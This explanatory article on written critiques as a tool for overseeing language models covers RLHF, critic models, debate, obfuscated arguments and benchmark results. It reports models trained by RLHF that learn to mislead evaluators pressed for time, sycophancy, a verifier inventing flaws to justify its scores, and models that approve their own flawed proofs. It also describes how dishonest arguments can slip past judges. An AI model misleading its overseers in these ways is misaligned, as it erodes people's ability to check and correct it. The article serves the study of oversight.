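# Written critiques as a tool for overseeing language models: legibility, robustness and human judgement

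## What critiques are and why overseers might want them

A critique is a written statement of one or more specific flaws in an answer. In research on language models (programs, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that produce text in reply to a prompt), a model usually writes the answer and often writes the critique too. The model that reads the question and answer and lists the flaws is called a critic, and it may be a second model or the same one with a new prompt. The critique goes to an overseer, the person or model that has to decide whether the answer is good. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) was an early and clear statement of the hope that critics will point people to errors they would otherwise miss.

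### Training on human ratings

Missed errors matter because developers train models on human judgements, mostly by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid raters look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. (The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains why they compare instead of giving marks: marks come out inconsistent.) Raters are too slow and costly to consult at every step of training, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the raters' choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out a score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the usual form. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then the predicted probability that a rater prefers y to another answer y′ is

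σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores predict that raters will split evenly between two answers, and a 2-point lead predicts that about 88% will prefer the higher-scoring one. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

This procedure does not check whether an answer is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities: the true quality of an answer, the rating that a person short of time gives it, and the reward model's imitation of that rating. Training increases the third. An error that raters overlook therefore doesn't lower an answer's reward, and may raise it if the answers that contain the error also look more confident or more complete. While studying sycophancy, the tendency to agree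 with a user's mistaken belief, Shapira and colleagues proved more generally that under light training, the frequency of any trait changes roughly in proportion to the covariance between that trait and the reward. So an overlooked error becomes more common if it tends to occur in high-scoring answers, and stays about as common if it is unrelated to the score.

Wen and colleagues measured the effect on people by training two models of about seven billion parameters, weak by current standards, against stand-ins for human ratings. One model answered questions about long passages and the other solved programming problems. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. Training raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but barely changed the share of outputs that were correct. In one of the reading set-ups, evaluators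 accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. More time would presumably have helped them, but raters in commercial pipelines are also short of time.

Hiring more raters may not solve this. Raters who work under the same conditions can share the same bias, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that checking whether they agree will not remove it. The standard test of a reward model, its accuracy at picking the better answer, is also not very sensitive to label errors. When Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped 10% of the preference labels at random before training a small reward model, the model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

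The difficulty also grows as models improve, because the mistakes that remain are subtler. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) called this trend a fundamental limitation of RLHF. Scalable oversight means supervising models on tasks that are too hard or too numerous for people to check unaided. Most methods use models to help, and critiques are about the simplest help a model could give.

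### What counts as a critique

The usual definition of a critique comes from Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Their critic receives a question and an answer and returns text that points out a flaw. In one example, a model had summarised a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. The raters who wrote training examples were told to keep each critique to one problem and to avoid remarks like "This answer could be better". McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used a stricter format in which the critic attaches each comment to a quoted piece of the answer. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), which deals with video captions, sets a higher standard, requiring a critique to be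 accurate, cover every error and explain the remedy. The remedy helps whoever has to rewrite the caption, but an overseer who only has to accept or reject an answer doesn't need it.

A score rates an answer but doesn't identify its flaws. The distinction between scores and critiques is now a little less clear, because some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they give a score, and that reasoning is itself a critique when it names specific flaws. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) counts these models among the ways to get more out of human supervision.

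Saunders and colleagues also collected some explanations in favour of an answer, which they called "corroborations". These are less informative than critiques, because a wrong answer can still have many true points in its favour, while a single serious flaw is enough to reject it.

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It is part of producing the answer, not assessing it, and it is an unreliable record even of how the answer was produced. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites evidence that this reasoning can omit factors that biased the answer.

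A revised answer may well be better than the original, but an overseer who receives only the revision is no better equipped to judge it. McAleese and colleagues distinguish self-correction, which aims to improve the model's answer, from scalable oversight, which aims to improve a person's assessment of it.

The remaining methods, debate and consultancy, are the most similar to critiques. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two models take turns making short statements, usually in support of opposing answers, and a judge then decides between them. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer while the judge questions it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline, and researchers normally make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging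 strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested "open" consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and found that judges were as easily convinced when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one.

A critic argues once against an answer, and nobody replies. Saunders and colleagues note that this already amounts to a very short debate if the overseer accepts the answer unless the objection holds. Still, results on debate may not carry over to critiques, and they do not even carry over from one kind of judge to another. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, but mostly produced no comparable gain when weaker language models were the judges.

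### A worked example

McAleese and colleagues illustrate their critic, CriticGPT, with a small security problem. The task is to write a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution first converts the path to its full, absolute form and then applies this test:

`if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir):`

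The function converts the path to absolute form and raises an error if the result does not start with "/safedir". It looks right, and it passes the checks a rater in a hurry would probably think of. It accepts "/safedir/report.txt" and refuses "/etc/passwd". It also refuses "/safedir/../etc/passwd", a well-known trick for getting out of a directory, because the conversion removes the two dots.

CriticGPT commented on that line that checking a path with `startswith` is insecure, because a user could get round it with a similarly named directory or a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location). It recommended the function `os.path.commonpath` instead.

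A reader can confirm the point about names without running the code, by considering one test path such as "/safedir_private/salaries.txt". The path starts with "/safedir", and the `startswith` method compares characters without checking where a directory's name ends, so the function allows access to a file that it should refuse.

The claim about symbolic links is true but harder to check. Somebody would have to place a link inside "/safedir" that leads elsewhere, and the reader has to know that Python's conversion to an absolute path does not follow links. The proposed fix is only half right. `commonpath` compares whole directory names, which stops "/safedir_private", but links would still work if the rest of the code stayed the same. So even a good critique can have weak parts, and a reader can find them because each part is specific enough to test.

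Now suppose the overseer had instead received a score of 4 out of 7. The missing points might reflect the security hole, sparse comments or a dislike of the coding style, and trying a test path wouldn't show which. A colleague who would have given the code a 6 could only add a second number. Saunders and colleagues make a related complaint about comparisons, which typically take raters several minutes each and yield a single bit of information.

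### Legibility and robustness

People recommend critiques for two different benefits. One is legibility, which means that the overseer can read and contest the reasons for a judgement. The other is robustness, which means that a misleading answer is less likely to get a good verdict.

Legibility and robustness do not always occur together. Suppose a critic lists three true but trivial complaints about the "/safedir" code and omits the `startswith` problem. The critique is legible, but the overseer approves a function with a security hole. A detector that answers only "flawed" or "not flawed" could be very hard to mislead, but it would give the overseer no explanation to read. An overseer can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observe in *FindTheFlaws* that most experiments on scalable oversight have counted correct verdicts and paid far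 less attention to whether the judge found the actual error. They worry that this kind of success may not generalise to harder problems.

Robustness is the more demanding benefit because it depends on what critics leave out. A confirmed flaw is strong evidence against an answer, but a critic's silence is much weaker evidence in its favour. Zhang and colleagues show how random checks can provide stronger evidence. If a conference schedule has to meet J requirements and breaks at least one, an organiser who checks one at random will find a fault with probability at least 1/J. With 20 requirements, a faulty schedule passes 60 independent checks less than 5% of the time, however persuasively a model defends it. This guarantee depends on choosing the requirements at random. A critic chooses which flaws to mention, so the strength of its silence as evidence depends on its track record.

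### The argument in six premises

The full case for critiques depends on several claims being true. Any one of them could be false even if the others are true, so each needs its own test.

1. A stated flaw is easier to check than to find. Saunders and colleagues treat this as a key assumption of the whole approach, and they concede exceptions. A critique of a plan to deal with climate change may rest on economic claims that are as hard to assess as the plan.
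2. Models can state the flaws they detect. A model may separate good answers from bad ones by patterns that it cannot put into words, and then there is no critique to hand over.
3. Critics can be accurate enough. CriticGPT sometimes reported problems that did not exist, and OpenAI found that raters sometimes made mistakes after reading about them. "Enough" need not mean better than the model under review, though. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), critiques from a weak model helped a stronger one to improve its answers, on the condition that they did not mislead it.
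4. Judges that use critiques are harder to fool. This sounds close to obvious, but a judge that falls for a polished answer might also fall for a polished critique, or overlook a sound one.
5. The critique reflects the real grounds of the verdict. People are a poor precedent here. Wu had 50 raters choose between pairs of answers and explain their choices, and on some trials secretly showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. The raters caught 9% of the swaps. In some of the other cases they wrote out reasons for preferring an answer they had just turned down.
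6. People use critiques well. They have to check the claims, and not simply accept them, and they have to keep a real but trivial flaw from dragging down a good answer.

Not every use of critiques needs all six. Someone who has confirmed the "/safedir" flaw with a test path can reject the code, whatever led the critic to mention it. A judge's real reasons for a verdict matter when a developer reads its critiques to find out what it is rewarding. In automated training, where a model writes a critique before each score and no person sees it, human skill with critiques doesn't matter, and the value of the critiques depends largely on whether the judge has become harder to fool.

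## Is a flaw easier to check than to find?

The first premise rests on an analogy that Saunders and colleagues draw with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Finding the certificate may take far longer than checking it. In the analogy, the problem is whether an answer contains a flaw, and a critique is a certificate for "yes". The premise is that every flawed answer has a short critique that an overseer can confirm with much less work than finding the flaw would take.

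Saunders and colleagues used 3-SAT, a puzzle made up of a list of clauses, as one of their test tasks. Each clause can be satisfied in three ways. For example, (¬g ∨ f ∨ a) holds if g is false, f is true, or a is true. An answer sets every variable to true or false, and is correct only if all the clauses hold. In their example, the answer assigned values to nine variables, including a = false, f = false and g = true. An overseer without help would have to work down the list until a clause failed, which could take 120 lookups if there were 40 clauses. The critique identified (¬g ∨ f ∨ a) as the failing clause, which an overseer can confirm with three lookups.

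Checking the flaw is only a little easier than finding it here, because the critic can find the bad clause by reading down the list. The difference is much larger when an answer has to work in more cases than anyone could try. For example, the "/safedir" function has to refuse every path outside one directory. A critic may have to search hard for a path that gets through, but the overseer only has to try that one path. Finding an answer that has no valid critique is a harder kind of problem than those in NP, but Saunders and colleagues point out that the human still only has to recognise a valid critique. The analogy assumes that people never make mistakes and that models have unlimited computing power.

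A critique can prove that an answer is flawed but not that it is correct, because an answer is correct only if every possible objection fails. When a critic finds no flaw, the strength of that evidence depends on the critic's track record. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are flawed, and a critic flags 40 of the flawed answers and none of the correct ones. Of the 60 answers it doesn't flag, 10 are flawed, or one in six.

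Saunders and colleagues tested the rule "accept the answer unless a critique of it holds". Their model wrote several critiques of each summary and scored how helpful each one was, and the highest score counted against the summary. However many critiques the model wrote, this method was worse at telling honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones than asking the model directly whether the summary had flaws. The researchers suspected that the scoring favoured nitpicks over serious flaws, and thought that models larger than their 2022 one might do better.

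### How much checking costs

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) tested the premise more directly by varying how much reasoning OpenAI's automated code reviewer could do before commenting on a proposed change. They argue that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, whereas refuting a bad one usually takes a few well-aimed guesses and tests. Consistent with this, the reviewer caught a large share of the known serious bugs using a small fraction of the tokens (word fragments) that the code's generator had used. Extra reasoning mostly improved the reviewer's calibration and reduced false alarms.

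The advantage was less secure for model-written code. As the budget shrank, the reviewer's detection rate for known bugs fell faster on that code than on human-written code. The reviewer and the generator were the same underlying model, so the generated code may have contained the kinds of bug that this model tends to overlook.

The team acknowledges that the test set contained only issues people had already identified, so it could not show whether new findings from a longer review were correct. An earlier reviewer model had first raised these issues, which probably biases the test towards bugs that such reviewers find easily.

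### Weak critics and strong models

If flaws are easier to point out than to avoid, a weak model might be able to supervise a stronger one. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* tested this in June 2026. A strong model answered a question, a weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model then revised it. The main experiments used a strong model with 14 billion parameters and a weak one with 3.8 billion on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The paper also tested a smaller pair, with 8 and 1.7 billion parameters, on 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition.

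The table gives the percentage of questions for which at least one of several tries ended in a correct answer. For the last column, the experimenters looked for a critique that had turned a correct answer to a question into a wrong one, then reused it on all the answers to that question.

| Benchmark | Tries | No critique | Weak model's critiques | Misleading critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 74.8 | 77.3 | 68.2 |
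| GPQA Diamond | 16 | 83.8 | 90.4 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 4 | 72.3 | 84.6 | 81.6 |
| IFEval | 16 | 77.8 | 90.8 | 88.0 |
| AIME | 4 | 81.7 | 81.7 | not tested |
| AIME | 16 | 86.7 | 90.0 | not tested |

The critics were much weaker than the models they helped. On the AIME problems, the weak model solved 40% on its first try and the strong model solved 72%. The weak model's critiques still raised the strong model's first-try score to 75%, a gain of two problems.

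The comparison somewhat favours critiques, because each revised try uses two attempts by the strong model. In a fairer comparison, of eight revised tries with sixteen plain ones, the revised tries still score higher on GPQA Diamond (86.4% against 83.8%) and IFEval (88.1% against 77.8%), but solve one fewer problem on AIME.

On GPQA Diamond, misleading critiques led to worse results than no critique whenever the model had more than one try. On IFEval, misleading critiques still beat no critique by about ten points, so much of the gain there may have come from the model rereading the instructions. The experiment had no group that revised without a critique, so it did not test this explanation.

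The experimenters also trained strong models on the effects of these critiques. Average accuracy on held-out GPQA questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round. They kept a critique for training only if the revised answer matched a known solution, which nobody has in the situation that motivates scalable oversight.

A sound critique helps only if it changes the answer. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) studied teams of models that solve mathematics problems with a specialised reviewer. In one design, the reviewer was more precise than in the alternative, but its correct and useful critiques changed the next answer far less often, and the team corrected fewer mistakes.

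### When the person checking makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues dropped the assumption that people check perfectly. Their analysis, from September 2026, depends on two numbers. One is q, the highest chance that a check passes a false claim even when the person carries it out correctly. The other is c, the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case a botched check always passes, so the chance that a false claim gets through one real check is at most

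1 − c(1 − q).

The reviewer rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it after enough passes. To accept a false claim at most 5% of the time, the reviewer needs enough checks that the chances of a false claim passing each one multiply to 0.05 or less. This limit holds whatever the model says in the claim's defence, provided that q and c are right.

For a conference schedule that breaks one of its 100 requirements, a random check has q = 0.99. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, each pass is such weak evidence that a schedule must pass 332 checks in a row to be accepted. Human error could make a sound schedule fail any of these checks, so the guaranteed chance of accepting it is practically zero. Even an organiser who makes only one error in a thousand checks would need 299 passes, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule would be 74%, assuming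 that the model always supplied the right records.

A critic that identifies the broken requirement saves the organiser nearly all of this work, because the organiser can then reject the schedule after a single comparison. The critic does not make a sound schedule easier to accept.

Breaking a check into smaller ones can help if the small ones are easy enough. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to verify a matrix product that take the same total effort. Under their assumptions about human error, redoing the whole multiplication would miss up to 6.2% of wrong products, while five quick randomised checks would miss at most 3.3%. The assumed error rates are illustrative, and nobody has tested whether people can carry out such checks this reliably.

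### Cases where checking is hard

For some questions, assessing an objection takes as much knowledge as assessing the answer. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one model defended an answer while another questioned it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, it accepted 15% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and 67% of its right ones unchanged. On the much harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no longer a sign of correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which questioned GPT-5.5 on the same exam, did better, accepting 37% of the wrong answers and 74% of the right ones. Whether a flaw is easier to check than to find therefore depends on how much the checker knows as well as on the task.

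Some questions have no agreed facts to check against. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) warns that a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one in subjective domains than in mathematics.

Bugs that spread over many lines are harder to demonstrate by quoting code. Suppose one function returns a distance in metres and another, in a different file, reads it as feet. Each looks fine alone, so a critique that quotes only one of them proves nothing. Trębacz and colleagues report that a reviewer that sees only the changed lines often misses how they interact with the rest of the code. When they gave the reviewer access to the whole codebase and let it run programs, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. A test run that produces the wrong distance would let an overseer check the bug quickly, without working through a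 long explanation.

Debate can sometimes narrow a dispute in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a reviewer who says a function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The coder traces the calculation step by step, the reviewer challenges one call to a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can then look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

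### Flaws that nobody can locate

This narrowing works only if somebody knows where the flaw might be. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that in debates between people, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They named this the obfuscated argument problem. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know some step must be wrong, but neither knows which one.

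Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but they do not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks some number X, and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these statements is false. If an opponent could reliably tell which, they could find the factors by repeating the question for other values of X, but factoring a number this large takes far too much computation. So the opponent can only reply that at least one of the statements is wrong.

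Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the false argument looks so unlike an honest one. Their physics debates worried them more. They believed it was possible to construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and they could find no feature that distinguished these from honest arguments, which can also be long and can also fail if a single step is wrong. Almost every step in an obfuscated argument is correct, so inspecting some of the steps may not distinguish it from an honest argument, in which every step is correct. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who inspects 50 at random will miss it 95% of the time.

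An argument whose flaw is too hard to find defeats a critic as well as a debater. A short critique of the flaw exists, but no critic can search long enough to find it. This is different from noticing a flaw and being unable to put it into words. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted on arguments small enough for a search to find a single flaw, and on arguments robust enough to fail only if they contain many flaws.

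Later work turns this conclusion into a rule. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have one model break its argument into smaller claims and another estimate how likely each is to be true. The first model must then point to an estimate that is wrong. If neither can find the flaw, the model defending the argument loses. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, simplify the procedure and illustrate it with a claim that is true if most papers in a field support it:

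- Suppose the defender says that two thirds of the papers support the claim. If the claim is in fact false, at most half do, so at least a quarter of the papers on the defender's list do not belong there. An opponent who picks one from the list at random has at least a one-in-four chance of catching the lie, and a few picks will probably do it.
- Suppose the defender says that 50 of 99 papers support it. One bad paper would now overturn the result, so the opponent would have to check all 50. The rules let the opponent object that the argument is too fragile, and the defender loses.

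However, both procedures also reject true claims whose only available arguments are fragile. Li and colleagues proved that no procedure can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only to answer individual questions. These theorems are about idealised debaters, and the procedures deal with hidden flaws by not relying on arguments that could contain them.

### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is itself hard to assess, another model could criticise it, and a person could assess that second critique. In the complexity analogy, each extra round brings a harder class of problems within reach. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether the job really gets easier at each level. They recruited 32 graduates and gave them five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Tasks came to them at random from different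 levels, so that everyone worked at more than one. At the lowest level, a participant answered a question directly. At the next, a participant saw two earlier answers, with the reasoning, and wrote a critique that ended in a new answer. At the level above that, a participant also saw two such critiques and assessed them. (A critique in this experiment is therefore a comparison with a verdict, and need not name a flaw.)

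Accuracy rose at each level, from 66% to 83% to 91% on school mathematics. But each critique of critiques builds on four earlier pieces of work, and the same effort could have gone into collecting more answers or simple critiques and taking a majority vote. Compared with the better of those votes, critiques of critiques gained four percentage points in mathematics. In the other four subjects, they gained between zero and 1.6 points, at most one question in 64.

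The experimenters then replaced the earlier human work with output from two Qwen2.5 models, on questions the models answered better than the participants did. In mathematics, people had an accuracy of 44% when they worked alone and 69% when they compared two of the larger model's solutions, while the model itself scored 63%. Accuracy rose to 70% when people assessed the model's critiques, then fell to 66% one level higher. The highest level lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and subject and raised it in the other.

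Models gained little from assessing their own critiques, especially when both of the answers they were given were wrong. In those cases, Qwen2.5-14B reached the right answer 1.1% of the time as a critic and 1.6% as a critic of critiques, while Gemma 2 9B fell from 13.6% to 4.8%. Both are small models from 2024 that were not specially trained for the task, and Li and colleagues note that large-scale training for mathematical reasoning has since used one model to criticise a proof and another to criticise the critique.

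Another risk of using the same model at every level is that it may miss faults in its own critiques. In a small peer-review trial, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) had a model check critiques of a research paper for faults. The model judged one human reviewer's critique superficial and inaccurate. It rated its own critique 8 and found no faults in it, but a human supervisor who had gone back to the manuscript was concerned that the critique could be biased or insufficiently validated.

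## Can a model explain the flaws it detects?

A critic might detect a flaw without being able to state it, even if the flaw would be easy to check once stated. People have this problem too. Saunders and colleagues point out that most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular photo of a cat doesn't show a dog.

Saunders and colleagues distinguish three abilities. Generation is writing an answer, discrimination is telling whether an answer has a flaw, and critique is stating the flaw in words that a person can check. They trained one model on all three tasks, so that any information it can use to detect a mistake in one task should also be available in the others. Discrimination involves no explanation. The researchers ask the model whether an answer has flaws and compare the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No".

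The discriminator–critique gap is the difference between how well a model can detect that an answer is flawed and how well it can state the flaw. An overseer could learn of every flaw the model detects if there were no gap. If the gap is large, the overseer would approve some answers that the model scores as flawed, because its critiques contained no valid objection to them. Training would then reward those answers.

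Even if the score is better than the critique, training on the score is risky because a discriminator learns from labels, and on hard tasks the labels come from people who overlook flaws. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered yet. Raters would have labelled code containing it as sound, so the discriminator would learn to approve such code. A critic that has learned which claims people can confirm might still point out the vulnerability.

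### Measuring the gap

A probability and a paragraph of criticism are hard to compare directly, so Saunders and colleagues compared how useful each is for choosing between answers:

1. The model writes N answers to the same question. In the main experiments N was 2.
2. To measure discrimination, they pick the answer that the model rates least likely to be flawed.
3. To measure critique, the model writes a critique of each answer, even if it sees nothing wrong. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is. They pick the answer that comes off best, with an invalid critique counting as no flaw.
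4. They compare each pick with an average answer from the same model, which represents generation. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the pick wins, with a tie counting as half a win.

Testing discriminators by having them choose between answers to the same question avoids two problems with measuring plain accuracy. Models of different sizes make mistakes at different rates, which would distort a comparison of their accuracy as discriminators. A discriminator could also score well just by recognising which questions are hard.

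Even a perfect chooser cannot win every comparison. Suppose that the N answers all differ in quality and the chooser always picks the best, and that the average answer is a random draw from the same N. With probability 1/N, the draw is the chosen answer itself, which is a tie. Otherwise the chosen answer wins. The highest possible win rate is therefore

(1 − 1/N) + ½ × 1/N = 1 − 1/(2N),

or 75% when N is 2. Picking at random gives 50%. (If the opponent were a newly written answer instead, the ceiling would be N/(N + 1), or 67%.)

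Suppose a model writes two summaries for each of 100 questions, and its discriminator score picks the better one 80 times. Each chosen summary is then compared with one drawn at random from the same pair. In about 50 comparisons the two are the same summary, and these ties count as 25 wins. In the other 50, the chosen summary faces the rejected one and wins 80% of the time, which adds 40 wins, for a win rate of 65%. If critiques pick the better summary only 70 times, their win rate is 60%. The 5-point gap is a fifth of the difference between random choice (50%) and perfect choice (75%).

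For puzzles with a right answer, many pairs are tied because both answers are right or both are wrong. The win rate is then (1 + A − G)/2, where A is the accuracy of the chosen answers and G is the model's ordinary accuracy. A method that raises accuracy from 60% to 72% has a win rate of 56%.

### Results from 2022

Choosing an answer by discriminator score or by critiques generally beat an average answer, except where a model could not do the task at all. The score worked better than critiques on summaries and 3-SAT, and its lead on summaries stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Critiques worked better on six-digit addition and RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions. On most of the puzzles, critiques may have improved relative to the score as models got larger, but the trend on RACE was the opposite. OpenAI concluded that its models detected some problems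 that they "can't or don't articulate".

The gap on summaries persisted even when a person saw eight critiques of each summary and judged it by the most serious valid one. The person's choices improved but still fell short of the discriminator's. Critiques also became less reliable when there were more answers to choose from. Choosing the best of four summaries worked better than choosing the best of two, but choosing the best of eight may have worked worse than the best of four. Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that their critics would not make robust judges.

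### Do larger models criticise themselves better?

In a more encouraging result from the same experiments, stronger models wrote helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries more often than weaker models did of theirs, even though the flaws in the stronger models' summaries were harder for critics to identify. Raters found flaws in more than 85% of the summaries by the weakest of five models and in fewer than 70% of those by the strongest.

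Larger models became better at stating flaws, which is compatible with a constant discriminator–critique gap because they also became better at detecting flaws. They still left some of the flaws they detected unstated.

Saunders and colleagues were cautious about the trend. It was less clear on the puzzles, and they did not know whether it would survive reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of copying human examples. Developers now use reinforcement learning routinely, and the newer evidence on self-critique is mixed:

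- *AudioProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models find errors in step-by-step reasoning about sound recordings. Most of the stronger reasoning models did worse on their own reasoning than on that of other models. Only Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B did better on their own.
- In *Critique-Coder* (2025), a model with four billion parameters wrote ten solutions to each programming problem and then 64 critiques of each solution. Using the critiques brought no improvement, although the model had been through training in critique. This resembles the 2022 test, but without a person to discard invalid critiques.
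- Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that a model asked to prove a theorem and assess its own proof tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They then rewarded the model for honest self-assessment. Afterwards it made 32 attempts at each of a set of olympiad problems, and the proofs to which it gave its own highest scores were much better than its average proof.

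The audio result is consistent with the 2022 trend. A model can get better at criticising its own work as its size increases and still find other models' mistakes easier to spot, because the mistakes a strong model still makes tend to be the ones it cannot detect. The audio result is a reason not to rely on a model as the only critic of its own work, but the mathematics result suggests that training can reduce this weakness.

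### Other explanations for the gap

A discriminator can be right about an answer without having detected a flaw in it. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise from the writing style which rater wrote a summary, and guess that this rater's summaries often have flaws. That guess would improve its score without giving it a specific flaw to describe in a critique. Two answers from the same model can also differ in style, so the selection test does not rule out such cues.

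Critiques can be more useful than a discriminator's verdict even when the critic knows no more than the discriminator, because a person checks them before they count. Suppose a passage has two questions with four options each, and a person must choose between a fully correct set of answers and a set with one mistake. For each set, a critic that hasn't read the passage picks a question at random and claims that one of the other three options, also picked at random, is right. This claim is always wrong for the correct set but has a one in six chance (½ × ⅓) of being right for the flawed set, in which case the person knows which set to reject. If neither claim is right, the person chooses at random. The critic therefore leads to the right choice 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a discriminator that hasn't read the passage either.

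Saunders and colleagues suspected that this advantage explained why critiques did better on the simple tasks. They expected it to shrink in larger models, because those should learn to predict which critiques a person will accept. They also considered it a real benefit of keeping a person involved, and an overseer who uses critiques in practice would have it too.

The quality of the human ratings is another problem, at least for summaries. If raters systematically miss some type of flaw, a discriminator trained on their judgements may learn to miss it too, and the test would count the shared mistake as a success.

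Finally, a model may be able to state a flaw but not have learned to do so. The 2022 models learned by imitating critiques written by people, so they were unlikely to produce one that no rater would have written. Shao and colleagues improved a verifier's explanations by changing its reward. They first rewarded it for giving proofs the same scores as human experts, but it could earn full reward for a correct score while inventing flaws to justify it. When they also rewarded it for naming real flaws that justified the score, the average quality of its explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, while its scores stayed equally accurate. The model that graded the explanations had also supplied the reward, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

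### Measurements on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2022 selection test on models from 2025 or 2026. In the closest experiments, a model gives a verdict and an explanation together, and researchers count how often the verdict is right and how often the explanation is right too. This comparison is not quite the same, because a reasoning model usually works through an answer in writing before it gives a verdict, so its verdict may already depend on whether it found a flaw it could state.

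Recchia and colleagues found that models that detect flaws equally well can differ widely in how well they explain them. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about equally good at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but GPT-4o was much worse than the other two at identifying the error. The ranking also depended on the subject. o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did well on most of the datasets but was unusually poor at explaining errors in legal arguments.

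The most recent results come from mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models 888 university-level proofs written by other models. Experts had checked every proof and marked its first fatal error, if it had one. Another model compared each model's explanation of the error with the expert's, and its grades agreed with human graders' 96.7% of the time. The table shows percentages for five of the models.

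| Model | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3 | 55.1 | 21.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6 | 55.8 | 21.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 50.8 | 33.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0 | 39.1 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 3.6 |

Across all 11 models, the share of flawed proofs rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when a sound explanation was required. GPT-5.5 gave a wrong or incomplete explanation for about a quarter of the flawed proofs it rejected.

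Part of this is probably luck rather than knowledge that the model could not express. GPT-5.5 also rejected 21% of the valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a serious error. A reviewer this strict will reject some flawed proofs on equally trivial grounds and be right by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely rejected a valid proof and rarely gave a bad explanation for rejecting a flawed one, though it missed most of the flaws. Strictness may not explain everything, however, since Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected only 6% of valid proofs but lost 10 points when its explanations had to be sound.

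*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on choosing the better of two answers to everyday requests. Each model listed five reasons, and another model matched them against human experts' reasons. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons. o3-mini chose about as accurately as o3 but recovered only slightly more than half as many of the experts' reasons as o3 did.

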